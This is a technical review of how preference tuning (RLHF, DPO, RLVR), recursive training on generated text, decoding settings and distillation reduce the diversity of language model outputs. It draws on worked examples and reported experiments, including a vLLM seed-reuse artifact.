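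This is good evidence that raters favor typical answers, though equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organized answer may be both more predictable and more helpful, and the regression would then attribute a preference for clarity to typicality. A second test, on four other preference datasets, did not control for correctness. The base model assigned the preferred answer a higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the dataset and model, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of these datasets, so that result does not measure human preferences.

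The size of the effect on a trained model is much less certain, because Zhang and colleagues' estimate of α, 0.57, is consistent with anything from a negligible effect to a severe one. They fitted α to the average log-probability per token, but the exponent in the formula applies to the probability of a whole answer. Using 0.57 directly with β = 0.1 would give an exponent of 6.7, which is drastic sharpening. If raters actually respond to the average per token, and all answers are 200 tokens long, α must be divided by 200, and the exponent is only 1.03. Lowering β to 0.001 would raise it to about 3.9.

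The formula also uses the same model to measure familiarity and to set the KL penalty. Familiarity comes from the base model, but the penalty usually refers to the model after SFT. Where these differ, the optimum multiplies the SFT model's probabilities by a power of the base model's. This still favours conventional answers, but it no longer just sharpens one model's distribution. It could even make output more varied if SFT had concentrated it on answers that are improbable under the base model.

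### A target that is narrow by design

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that in common settings the optimum itself is narrow, so diversity would collapse even if training were perfect. People often blame the loss on faults in training instead, such as too little exploration or a poor optimizer. GX-Chen and colleagues call an optimum multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability, and describe two ways an optimum can fail this test.

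The first is a small β with unequal rewards. They describe β = 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.1 between two answers that the reference model considers equally likely multiplies the odds by exp(100), a number with 44 digits. If a reward model scores two good poems at 0.8 and 0.9, tuning in effect trains the language model never to write the first. Reward model scores contain noise, so an error of a few hundredths may decide which answer is favored.

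In the second case, rewards are equal but reference probabilities differ, as in mathematics problems where every correct answer earns 1. At any β, the optimum keeps the reference model's probability ratios between correct answers, so a correct solution that was 15 times rarer than another stays 15 times rarer.

A tuned model's output can be narrow because tuning created a concentration that the reference model did not have, or because the reference model was already lopsided and tuning failed to correct it. Only the first case counts as an effect of tuning when the comparison is with the same model without the tuning stage.

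One popular remedy is to switch the direction of the KL divergence, averaging over the reference model's answers instead of the trained model's, because this "forward" version is thought to cover every option. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is then βπ_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y)), where Λ is a constant above the highest reward. As before, answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the reference model, and a small β concentrates probability on the highest-reward answers.

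Their own remedy changes the reward by adding a bonus for answers that are above a quality threshold but rare under the reference model. The bonus is just large enough to make all answers above the threshold equally likely at the optimum. They tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, using open-ended prompts and a learned reward model. Two standard reinforcement learning methods lowered the average embedding distance between answers by 12%, from 0.220 to about 0.193, while a measure of distinct phrases rose from 0.41 to about 0.50. The modified reward produced even more distinct phrases and more distinct kinds of answer, but it did not restore the embedding distance. In these runs, standard training modestly reduced semantic diversity and increased lexical diversity, far from the near-total collapse that the formula allows.

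### Why no answer's probability reaches zero

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) seem to contradict this argument in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, where they rely on the KL penalty to prevent mode collapse. They point out that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimum does too. This follows from the formula, since exp(R(y)/β) is never zero for a finite reward.

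Both results hold, because a probability can be positive and still too small to matter. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, with a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1. After tuning, the worse answer has a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so a researcher who sampled fifty answers would have roughly a 1 in 440 chance of seeing it. The richness of the full distribution is unchanged, but its collision probability has risen from 0.5 to almost 1, and richness counted in any practical sample also falls. The KL penalty keeps the worse answer's probability above zero, and the size of β determines how likely that answer is to appear in a sample.

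A different prompt can sometimes bring such answers back. When Zhang and colleagues asked a chat model to name a US state, it answered California 95% of the time. When they asked for several states with a probability for each, the averaged probabilities came close to the frequencies of state names in a large pretraining corpus. In creative writing, this kind of request produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request. The model could evidently still produce the alternatives, but the new prompt has its own distribution of answers, so we can't use it to infer how likely Ohio was under the old one.

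### What DPO and RLVR suppress

DPO aims at the same optimum without a reward model. Rearranging the formula gives the reward for which any given model would be optimal:

R(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. For each pair in the data, DPO trains the model to raise this implied reward for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It therefore suppresses whatever distinguishes rejected answers from preferred ones in that dataset. If raters chose answers that mention rivers over answers that mention thieves, the tuned model will mention thieves less often.

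β protects rejected answers less reliably in DPO than in the RLHF formula. The loss for each pair is −log σ(g), where g is the gap in implied reward and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. This loss keeps shrinking as g grows. If one answer wins every comparison in the data, no finite gap is the best one, and longer training can push the loser's probability toward zero at any β. In practice developers stop well before that, so the amount of training matters as well as β.

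RLVR suppresses wrong answers. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) prove that as β approaches zero, the optimum becomes the base model with its incorrect answers removed and the relative probabilities of the correct ones unchanged. For example, if the base model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the third is wrong, the new probabilities are 0.625, 0.375 and 0. Collision probability rises from 0.38 to 0.53, even though only a wrong answer was removed. A fall in diversity after RLVR is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers measure the diversity of correct answers separately.

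Actual training seems to remove more than errors. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes a frequent pattern in RLVR in which pass@1 improves but pass@k gets worse. This cannot happen at the optimum on the training problems, because removing wrong answers makes each attempt more likely to succeed, which raises pass@k for every k. A drop must come either from problems outside the training set, where the formula does not guarantee an improvement, or from training that does not reach the optimum.

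### Whether the route to the optimum causes collapse

Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the direction of the KL divergence. Maximizing the RLVR objective amounts to minimizing KL(π ‖ π*), which penalizes the model π heavily for giving answers outside the target distribution π* but only lightly for ignoring some answers inside it. GX-Chen and colleagues reply, in effect, that the direction matters only when a model is too rigid to match the target. In their simulations, a flexible model matched a target with several peaks whichever direction was used.

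The two positions are compatible if training stops short of the optimum. Kruszewski and colleagues tested this on proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They kept the target fixed and varied only the measure of distance to it, which still affected coverage. Versions close to forward KL had the best pass@256 of all the methods they compared, while versions close to the usual reverse KL had better pass@1.

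Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, go further and argue that maximizing average reward causes collapse by itself. They analyse a simple model that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes, with no KL penalty and idealized training in infinitely small steps. If pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and aᵢ is its reward minus the current average reward, then

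d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

The update to each outcome is multiplied by that outcome's probability. Two equally good outcomes have the same advantage over the average, but the more common one gets a larger update because the model samples it more often.

With rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the same three answers have an average reward of 0.8, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. The first gets a push of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the second gets 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the ratio between their shares grows from its starting value of 1.7 to 1. Solving the equation gives a ratio of about 3.8 to 1 when the wrong answer's share has dropped to 1%, and 9.5 to 1 when it has dropped to 0.1%. The KL-regularized optimum would have left the ratio at 1.7 to 1. The drift slows as errors disappear, because the advantage of a correct answer shrinks toward zero.

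Sinha and colleagues overstate the result when they call collapse inevitable even with equal rewards. If every outcome earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and their equation gives no drift. Drift requires some outcomes to be worse than others. They also write that the equation holds regardless of KL regularization, but a KL penalty adds its own term to the update, and with enough training that term pulls the model back toward π*. Elsewhere in the paper, they themselves describe the penalty as a force that opposes collapse and needs careful tuning.

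Their argument fits one experiment better than the theory of the optimum does. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both numbers and none for anything else. At the optimum, the two numbers would keep the ratio they had in the base model. In all but one of the ordinary runs, across several values of β, the model instead ended up giving only one number. This was usually 1, which was more likely at the start, but some runs settled on 2. The optimum can never favour 2 over 1, so those runs must have drifted there during training. A modified reward designed to make the two numbers equally likely kept both in use in many runs.

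Sinha and colleagues report a similar failure on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions. A model trained with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, put most of its probability on one region, even with a bonus for randomness. When each reward was divided by the frequency of its outcome, common outcomes no longer gained extra weight from being common, and the model covered all four regions. Its distance from the intended distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional version the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

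Some RLVR developers set β to zero, which leaves nothing to oppose the drift. Others set a positive β that does not have its intended effect. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual GRPO implementation, which adds an estimate of the KL divergence directly to the training loss, computes the wrong gradient and so does not optimize the stated objective. With the simplest estimator, the penalty's average gradient is zero, so training should behave as though there were no penalty. Two runs with the same reported β may therefore have quite different protection against collapse.

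### Early evidence from RLHF

In an early controlled comparison, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) examined each stage of RLHF separately. They measured variety in wording, topic and logical content, among answers to one prompt and across prompts. RLHF models were significantly less diverse than SFT models on several of these measures, but they performed better on inputs unlike their training data.

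The comparison of SFT and RLHF models is now mainly of historical interest, because the models are several generations old and current recipes combine SFT, DPO and RLVR. Its design is still useful because RLHF normally starts from the SFT model, so comparing the two separates the effect of RLHF from narrowness that was already present. It does not separate the effect of the objective from that of the preference data, so it cannot show whether typicality bias or a low β caused the narrowing.

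### What the mechanism predicts

Any diversity loss caused by preference tuning should appear within a single training run, between the reference model and the tuned one, even if no model trains on its predecessor's text. A direct test is to repeat the run with the same prompts and settings but give every answer the same reward. The optimum is then the reference model, and the average drift that Sinha and colleagues describe vanishes. Narrowing that persists under a constant reward would have to come from another cause, such as sampling noise or a fault in the training code. If developers train another model on the tuned model's answers and then tune that one too, the factor exp(R(y)/β) applies again, but each application still happens within a single tuning run.

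The loss should also be uneven across prompts, largest where the reward separates answers widely and small where all plausible answers score alike. Under typicality bias, the answers that disappear should be those to which the base model gave low probability, even when they are as good as the answers that remain. A rare answer that raters like should become more common, which is hard to explain by a general loss of rare content. After RLVR, the answers lost should be mostly wrong ones, and any further loss among correct answers should fall mainly on those that were already rare. Measurements on published checkpoints show losses at the DPO and RL stages, but an average over all prompts can hide these patterns.

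Finally, raising β with the reward scale fixed should bring the tuned model's diversity back toward the reference model's, provided the implementation computes the penalty correctly. Diversity may not move steadily in that direction, since a moderate β gave more even answers than either extreme in the metaphor example. At a very large β, tuning changes almost nothing, so any remaining narrowness was already in the reference model and must come from the pretraining corpus or the SFT data.

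## How repeated training on generated text narrows output

Preference tuning narrows output when a reward favours some answers over others, but repeated training on generated text can narrow it without a reward, because the finite sample generated in each round can miss rare content. How quickly diversity falls depends on the sample's size, the settings used to generate it, and whether human text stays in the training data. A quirk of the sampling software can also greatly speed up the loss.

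### Loss from resampling

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case. A model assigns a probability to each of several items, such as the possible next words in one context. It generates n items, and the next model's probabilities are the frequencies in that sample. Since the new model fits its training data perfectly, the only error comes from random sampling.

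Suppose the old model has collision probability C. Two draws from the new model amount to two random picks from the n sampled items. With probability 1/n both picks land on the same place in the sample, so they must match. Otherwise they land on two different places, which the old model filled independently, and they match with probability C on average. The new model's expected collision probability is therefore

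C′ = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) C

Subtracting both sides from 1 gives

1 − C′ = (1 − 1/n)(1 − C)

The quantity 1 − C is the chance that two draws differ. Each round multiplies its expected value by 1 − 1/n, so after m rounds the expected value is (1 − 1/n)^m times its initial value. If n is 1,000, about 90% of the initial value remains after 100 rounds and about half remains after 700.

Rare items disappear much sooner. An item with a probability of 0.001 appears once on average in a sample of 1,000, but the chance that it doesn't appear at all is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. If it doesn't appear, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model in the series can produce it.

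Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, work out how long such items last. In a large corpus, a word's chance of surviving depends on how often it occurred in the original data and on the number of rounds. Their formula gives these chances:

| Occurrences in the original data | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
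| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

When a model is repeatedly trained on generated text, a word that occurs ten times as often as another lasts roughly ten times as long. Rare words therefore tend to disappear first, so richness (the number of distinct words) can fall steeply while collision probability (the chance that two randomly drawn words are the same) barely changes.

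Resampling does not favour any item. Seddik and colleagues prove that repeated resampling always ends with one item holding all the probability, and that each item's chance of being the one left equals its original probability. If a model compares time to a river, a thief or a weaver with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a fifth of such loops will end with only weavers. Averaged over many loops, each metaphor keeps its original share in every round. A reward that favours rivers would instead raise the river's share in every loop. Repeating a loop with new random draws can therefore help distinguish the two causes. If different answers win in different repeats, sampling loss is the likely cause. If the same answer keeps winning when it did not start out dominant, the process is biased toward it.

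How much this matters for real models depends on what n counts. Suresh and colleagues expect forgetting to be slow, because a frequent word occurs many times in a huge training set. But Seddik and colleagues point out that n counts the examples of one context, and most long contexts are rare, so variety within a context could disappear quickly. Neither estimate transfers directly to a neural network, which applies what it learns in one context to others and rarely gives any word a probability of exactly zero.

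### Losses from decoding and model error

Developers often generate text at a temperature below 1, which raises every probability to a power above 1 and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the next model learns this sharpened distribution exactly and generates at the same temperature, the powers multiply. At a temperature of 0.7, the power is 1.43 after one round, 2.9 after three and 35 after ten. If each metaphor were a single token, the river metaphor's share would rise from 0.5 to 0.77 after three rounds and to practically 1 after ten.

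A larger sample does not prevent the loss caused by sampling at a low temperature, which increases the share of the most common answer each time the loop repeats. The formula for this effect has the same form as the one for typicality bias, in which raters reward familiar text. A loop run at a low temperature can therefore look like tuning toward conventional answers. Running the loop again at a temperature of 1 would distinguish the two causes.

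Top-p sampling, a form of truncation, keeps only the most likely tokens, as many as it takes for their combined probability to reach a threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, the river and the thief are enough, so the weaver disappears in the first round. The two remaining options then have probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. Both are needed to reach 0.75, so truncation removes nothing more. In this simple case, we'd expect truncation to cause a sudden early loss and then stability, whereas a low temperature keeps sharpening the distribution.

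Liu and Han (2026) directly compared temperatures in *Break Step*. They trained StableLM-2-1.6B, a small base model, on its own text and measured the fraction of four-word sequences in 800 generated texts that were distinct. At a temperature of 1.0, the fraction stayed at 0.999 through five rounds. At 0.7, it fell from 0.991 to 0.945 in five rounds and to 0.916 in six. Every text in these runs had its own random draws, and both settings used top-p sampling at 0.95 and penalties on repeated words, so temperature was the only intended difference. The drop at 0.7 is much smaller than the idealized formula suggests. One reason may be that Liu and Han restarted from the original base model in every round, so fine-tuning moved it only part of the way toward the sharpened text.

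Model error is harder to isolate. A network may be too small, or trained too briefly, to reproduce its sample, and its mistakes feed into the next round. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, treat recursive training as a random walk. The sample size determines the length of each step, and systematic fitting error makes the walk drift in one direction. For the mean of a bell curve with a variance of 1, the variance of the estimate is the sum of 1/n over all rounds, where n is each round's sample size. That sum grows without limit if every sample is the same size, but never exceeds twice its first term if each sample is twice as large as the one before. Xu and colleagues prove that preventing collapse requires sample size to grow faster than linearly with the round number, and faster still when the fitting method has a substantial bias.

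Collapse in that result means a growing error in the estimated parameters, which can accompany a shrinking variance, as in the earlier toy bell-curve loop. In that loop, the drifting mean made the error grow without limit. Xu and colleagues show that this can also happen when the mean is known, because the expected squared error of the fitted variance diverges even as the probability that this variance is close to zero approaches 1. Nearly every run loses its variety, but a few runs with enormous variances dominate the average. Researchers who average several training loops should therefore report the individual runs as well.

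Seddik and colleagues tried to reduce model error by training a small transformer, which predicts text one character at a time, on Shakespeare and treating it as the true source of the text. They then trained successors with the same architecture and settings, which could in principle represent the source exactly. Successors trained only on generated text still drifted further and further from the first-round model, which suggests that finite sampling is enough to cause drift in a neural network too. The distance stayed stable when the original data was mixed in.

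### Replacing human text or adding to it

The loss compounds because each round's sample replaces the last one. Shumailov and colleagues established this design in their 2024 paper, although they also tested keeping a tenth of the original data. In the same year, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues studied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* what happens when developers keep the original data and add each round's output to it. He, Xu and Cheng report in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) that Gerstgrasser's team proved that test error stays bounded in a regression setting, and also avoided collapse in experiments with language models and image generators.

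The resampling calculation explains why accumulation helps so much. Suppose each round adds n generated items to a pool that began with n human ones, and the next model fits the whole pool. New items make up half of the pool after the first addition and a third after the second, so each round's sampling error has progressively less weight. When the pool grows to t batches, the expected value of 1 − C, the chance that two draws differ, is multiplied by 1 − 1/(nt²). Multiplying these factors from t = 2 onward over infinitely many rounds gives about 1 − 0.64/n. With n at 1,000, accumulation removes less than 0.1% of the initial chance that two draws differ, however many rounds are run. Replacement removes 10% of it in the first 100 rounds and eventually all of it.

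Accumulation also requires more compute each round, because each model trains on more data than the last. Seddik and colleagues simulated a version that fixes each model's training set at ten items, drawn at random from the human data and the output of all earlier models. Only one of 100 runs had shrunk to a single item by round 500. When the ten items came from only the most recent few models, collapse still happened, though it took longer than when each round's data replaced the last. Early data seems to protect against collapse as long as it can still be drawn, even as its share of the pool shrinks.

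A third design trains every model on the same N human items plus n items from the latest model. The formula of Seddik and colleagues predicts surprisingly little loss of diversity in this case. For the three metaphors, with an initial collision probability of 0.38 and 1,000 human examples, adding 1,000 generated examples per round raises the collision probability to a long-run value of about 0.381. Adding 100,000 per round gives almost the same figure. The richness of the training data also cannot fall below that of the human examples, since they are all included in every round.

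Seddik and colleagues nevertheless recommend using far less generated text than human text, because the distance between later models and the first one grew in their simulations as they added generated text, even though collision probability stayed roughly constant. They also derive a limit on n that guarantees a small distance, which requires the generated data to be exponentially smaller than the human data. But that limit is a sufficient condition and probably a very cautious one, so a model trained on more generated text than this won't necessarily lose diversity.

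Preventing collapse is also easier than improving the model. If all generated text derives from one fixed batch of human data, as He and colleagues observe, it cannot contain more information about the world than that batch did. Generated text can help when new human data arrives in every round and the old data is no longer available, for example because privacy law required its deletion. The previous model's output then preserves some of the information in the deleted data. For equal amounts of new human and generated data, they find that the best weight on the human data is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. Simply pooling the two is always worse than using the best weighting. These results concern estimation error in fairly simple statistical models, so the exact weight is unlikely to apply to a chatbot.

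### A control trained on human text

Any loop also involves a lot of extra fine-tuning, which can itself narrow a model's output. An experiment therefore needs a control series of models that receives the same amount of training on human text. *Learning by Surprise* (Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues, 2024) includes one. In each of ten rounds, the researchers had Llama2-7B continue 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, news articles and scientific abstracts, then fine-tuned it on its continuations. They fine-tuned the control series on 1,000 human documents per round, with the same settings.

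On average, documents used their words about 7.5% less evenly after ten rounds of training on generated text, with no such decline in the human-text series. Evenness here is a document's word entropy divided by the highest value possible for its number of distinct words. Next-token probabilities also became more concentrated, and accuracy on a test of common-sense sentence endings dropped by about 23%. Three other models gave similar results.

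The measure probably understates the damage. By round five, one continuation of a passage about a Bulgarian church was just "The church is a" repeated over and over. Four words repeated equally often have the highest possible evenness, so a loop like this can score well when measured on its own.

The control rules out extra training as the whole explanation, but the two series also differed in the human text they used. The model continued the same 1,000 passages in every round, so each training document began with human text that the model had already seen. The control drew a new random sample of human documents each time. Gambetta and colleagues note that repeated fine-tuning on the same human text can cause similar symptoms. A closer control would have used the human continuations of the same 1,000 passages.

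The other difference is that Gambetta and colleagues generated text with a temperature of 0.6, a top-p threshold of 0.9 and a limit of 50 candidate tokens. These settings all favour likely words, so even one round of generated text was less varied than the model's full distribution. The experiment is good evidence that this way of generating and retraining narrows output, but it can't show how much of the loss came from finite sampling and how much from truncation.

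A further test by the same team suggests that training on predictable text narrows a model's output even when people wrote the text. The team sorted 10,000 human documents and 10,000 generated ones into ten groups each, by how well the original Llama2-7B predicted them, and fine-tuned a fresh copy on each group. The most predictable groups left the model with the most concentrated next-token probabilities. This held for human documents too, though generated text did more harm overall. The team then trained each round on the 1,000 documents that the current model found most surprising, chosen from a pool of human and generated text. This largely prevented collapse, but the method still depends on human writing, because nearly all the documents it selected were human.

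### Restarting or carrying the weights forward

Gambetta and colleagues fine-tuned each model from its predecessor, so damage passed from round to round through the model's weights as well as the text. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) separate these two routes in *SIGMA*. They ran 50 rounds with OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, on 1,000 short passages of software documentation. In one series, they fine-tuned the original base model in every round, so only text carried over. In the other, they continued from the previous round's weights. Neither series included human-written continuations, and both generated text at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95.

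Their main measure uses the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the embeddings of the models' answers, as the Vendi Score does, but adds up their logarithms. It falls sharply when the answers stop varying in some direction, even a minor one. Changes from the starting value were:

| Round | Restarting from the base model | Carrying weights forward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −51 | −51 |
| 5 | −139 | −127 |
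| 6 | −135 | −156 |
| 8 | −159 | −483 |
| 16 | −169 | −266 |
| 20 | −136 | −1,223 |
| 35 | −159 | −305 |
| 50 | −151 | −1,537 |

The two series are hard to tell apart for about six rounds, so inheriting weights added little to the loss of diversity in that period. After that, the series with inherited weights lost far more. Its diversity also fluctuated widely, recovering most of the loss by round 35 before falling again, so the final figure alone is a poor measure of the size of the effect.

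The series that restarted from the base model seems to drop quickly over five rounds and then plateau, with values moving between about −108 and −181, although Gu and colleagues describe it as a gradual contraction. A plateau makes sense if each restart brings back what the base model learned from human text. The series still lost substantial diversity. Its share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.73 to 0.33, compared with 0.72 to 0.25 when weights carried forward. The collision probability of phrases rose about 130-fold with restarts and nearly 1,000-fold without them.

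By round 50, a model that inherits its weights has made 250 passes over small training sets, while one that restarts has made only five. Part of the difference in their results could come from prolonged training of any kind. The comparison lacks a series trained for equally long on human text, which would show how much.

Liu and Han's results agree with the early rounds. When they carried StableLM-2-1.6B's weights over from each round to the next, the fraction of distinct four-word sequences was 0.998 after five rounds, almost the same as with restarts. They used a larger model and only one pass over the data per round, so their experiment doesn't show whether the two series would have separated later.

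### Random draws that repeat

The resampling theory predicts a slow loss of diversity, but researchers have reported repeated phrases within ten rounds in some experiments. Liu and Han trace one kind of fast collapse to the random numbers used to generate the text. Their loop began with the openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, 8 to 16 words long. In each round, a model continued 4,200 of these openings, a filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on them.

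vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, generated the text. At each step, it draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary, divides each token's probability by that token's number, and outputs the token with the highest ratio. Because the numbers follow an exponential distribution, the chance of selecting each token exactly equals its probability. A user can supply a seed, a starting value that makes the random numbers reproducible.

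When a user gives one seed to a whole batch of requests, every request receives the same random numbers at the same step. If a token's number is very small, the model picks that token in many unrelated texts. In one batch from StableLM-2-1.6B, the word "in" appeared at the same step in 262 of 800 continuations, when about five would have been normal. Each text is still a valid sample from the model, so checking texts individually cannot reveal the problem.

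Liu and Han describe what happens next with a simple formula. If a token has probability p and its random number is x, the token wins in a share of texts equal to

w = exp(−x(1 − p)/p)

Averaged over all possible values of x, this share is p. But suppose p and x are both 0.05. The token then appears in 39% of the texts. If fine-tuning moves the model halfway toward that share, p rises to 0.22. If the next round uses the same seed, x is again 0.05, and the token appears in 84% of the texts. Fine-tuning then raises p to 0.53, and in the following round the share is 96%. A new seed would have given the token a new x, which on average would neither help it nor hold it back. The formula is a simplification, since each round actually restarts from the base model, but it shows how a token's chance advantage can grow when the seed is reused.

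Liu and Han compared four ways of assigning seeds to find out which part of the problem mattered. The last two columns show the fraction of four-word sequences that were distinct before training and after three rounds.

| Seed rule | Shared by the batch | Repeated every round | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed | Yes | Yes | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.983 → 0.051 |
| Fresh | Yes | No | 0.981 → 0.955 | 0.983 → 0.981 |
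| Fixed per request | No | Yes | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
| Independent | No | No | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

For StableLM-2-1.6B, sharing the seed reduced diversity by 0.044 after three rounds, compared with independent seeds, and repeating it reduced diversity by 0.001. Doing both reduced it by 0.847. About 0.80 of that is an interaction, meaning the separate effects of sharing and repeating don't account for it. The prompts, model and fine-tuning recipe were the same throughout, so the seeds must have caused the difference.

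Seven of the eight models that Liu and Han tested showed the same pattern, falling to between 0.045 and 0.38 with a replayed seed but staying at or above 0.98 with independent ones. In the StableLM-2-1.6B series, the phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" appeared in 2 of 800 texts at the start, then in 16, 577 and finally all 800. The random numbers had produced this nonsense phrase by accident, and the model had not favoured it.

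By then the loss came partly from the model's weights as well as the sampling software. When Liu and Han gave each request its own seed and generated new text from the damaged model, the fraction of distinct sequences recovered to 0.82. But the phrase still appeared in 46% of the texts, so the model had learned it over three rounds of training. The loss could also spread to text generated with normal random draws. In a StableLM-3B series where only 30% of requests used the replayed seed, the fraction of distinct sequences among the other 70% fell from 0.999 to 0.976 by round three and 0.826 by round five.

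Changing the seed each round, but sharing it across all requests in that round, only partly fixes the problem. Over eight rounds, one phrase still grew to 15% of texts from StableLM-3B, and another jumped to 30% of texts from Minitron-4B. Giving every request its own seed removes the problem. Liu and Han recommend deriving each seed from the round and request number to keep the experiment reproducible.

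### What remains with independent draws

Models still change when the seeds are independent. Five of the eight models drifted slowly. After three rounds, their text was between a third harder and about twice as hard to predict for GPT-2-large, which Liu and Han used as an outside evaluator. This change fits the gradual build-up of error that the theory describes, but it does not measure loss of variety.

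Three models became incoherent instead. Granite-3.3-2B produced a jumble of words in round two, and by round three 93% of its texts contained long runs of symbols. Its fraction of distinct four-word sequences was 0.996 because each text contained different nonsense. The other two, both Qwen models, deteriorated more slowly into lists of words and sudden changes of language. Liu and Han did not test whether other prompts or another fine-tuning recipe would have prevented the incoherence.

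The fraction can also stay near 1 while rare words disappear, because almost any four-word sequence in ordinary prose is distinct. Srivastava's GPT-2, for example, lost many of its distinct words even at a temperature of 1. Liu and Han therefore show that repeated phrases don't spread quickly without replay, but not that rare content survives.

The evidence has other limits too. Most combinations of model and seed rule were tested in only one series, and all the models have between 1 and 4 billion parameters. The effect itself is hardly in doubt, though, because a second starting seed reproduced the contrast between replayed and independent seeds in three models, and the gap between 0.15 and 0.999 is far larger than the differences of up to 0.017 between repeats of the same run.

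### Earlier reports of fast collapse

At least one published study used a seed in this way. Liu and Han examined the code for *Collapse or Thrive*, in which Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2-27B on its own output. In each call to vLLM, the script sends 64 identical empty prompts and requests 64 texts for each, with the same seed for every prompt. vLLM varies the seed among the 64 texts for one prompt but not between prompts, so the call returns 64 copies of each of 64 distinct texts. In the study's released data for one round, three quarters of the rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times each.

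When the prompts are identical, a shared seed produces whole copies instead of shared phrases. In the resampling model, two random picks from such a sample are 64 times as likely to come from the same original draw, so 1 − C shrinks about 64 times as fast per round. Liu and Han did not rerun the study with separate seeds, and we don't know how much of the reported collapse came from the copies.

They also did not check other studies, so their result is no reason to dismiss every report of fast collapse. Gambetta and colleagues' settings look like those of Hugging Face's text generator, which draws separately for each text in a batch. Their temperature was 0.6, and in Liu and Han's tests on the two StableLM models, a replayed seed had no noticeable effect at 0.7. Gu and colleagues assigned a fixed seed to each passage. Even if they reused those seeds in every round, that would be repetition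 without sharing, which did almost no harm in the four-way comparison. The narrowing in both studies probably has other causes, such as truncated sampling or long training on small datasets.

A fast collapse is harder to interpret when the seeding method is unreported. It could reflect the model and its data, or it could be an accident of one set of random numbers. Existing data can often show which, without a new training run. Before any training, when five of Liu and Han's models generated texts with a shared seed, between 6% and 9% of the texts began with the same three words as another text in the batch. With separate seeds, at most 0.3% did.

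## How a student model inherits a teacher's narrowness

A base model fine-tuned only on a preference-tuned chatbot's answers can become as narrow as the chatbot, even without preference tuning itself. This fine-tuning is also one round of training on generated text, so the lost diversity can look like the effect of either preference tuning or recursive training.

A student model's narrowness can result from both training on generated text and preference tuning, even if the student itself was never preference-tuned. If the teacher's developers had skipped their preference stage, the student might have been more varied. Anyone who attributes a student's narrowness to preference tuning therefore has to specify which model's tuning they mean.

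### What the student copies

SFT minimizes cross-entropy, the average of −log π(token) over the training text. It is lowest when the student's probabilities match the frequencies in that text. Those frequencies can differ from the teacher's probabilities because the developer chooses a decoding temperature and often discards some answers.

For example, a teacher might start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the river, thief and weaver metaphors, and preference tuning with typicality bias might then square and rescale them. The developer samples answers at a temperature of 0.7 and passes them to a judge model, which keeps 90% of the river answers and 60% of the others. If each metaphor is a single token, the shares change as follows:

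| Step | River | Thief | Weaver | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher before preference tuning | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Teacher after preference tuning | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Answers sampled at temperature 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Answers the judge keeps | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.71 |

Preference tuning adds 0.12 to the collision probability, and the developer's sampling and filtering add another 0.21. A student that copies the final answers perfectly will be much narrower than its teacher is at a temperature of 1, and most of the total increase in collision probability will come from sampling and filtering rather than preference tuning.

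The copying itself tends not to narrow output further. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, prove that when cross-entropy training reaches an optimum,

H(student) = H(source) + KL(source ‖ student)

where H is the average entropy of the next token and the source is whatever distribution produced the training text. The KL divergence is never negative, so on average the student is at least as spread out as its source. A student too small to match the source becomes more uncertain instead of more repetitive. The right-hand side also equals the training loss, which makes the result easy to check. In OLMo 2 models of several sizes, entropy closely matched the loss on the data each model had last trained on, after both pretraining and SFT. SFT still lowered the models' entropy, which Zucchet and Linderman attribute to the low entropy of the fine-tuning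 data.

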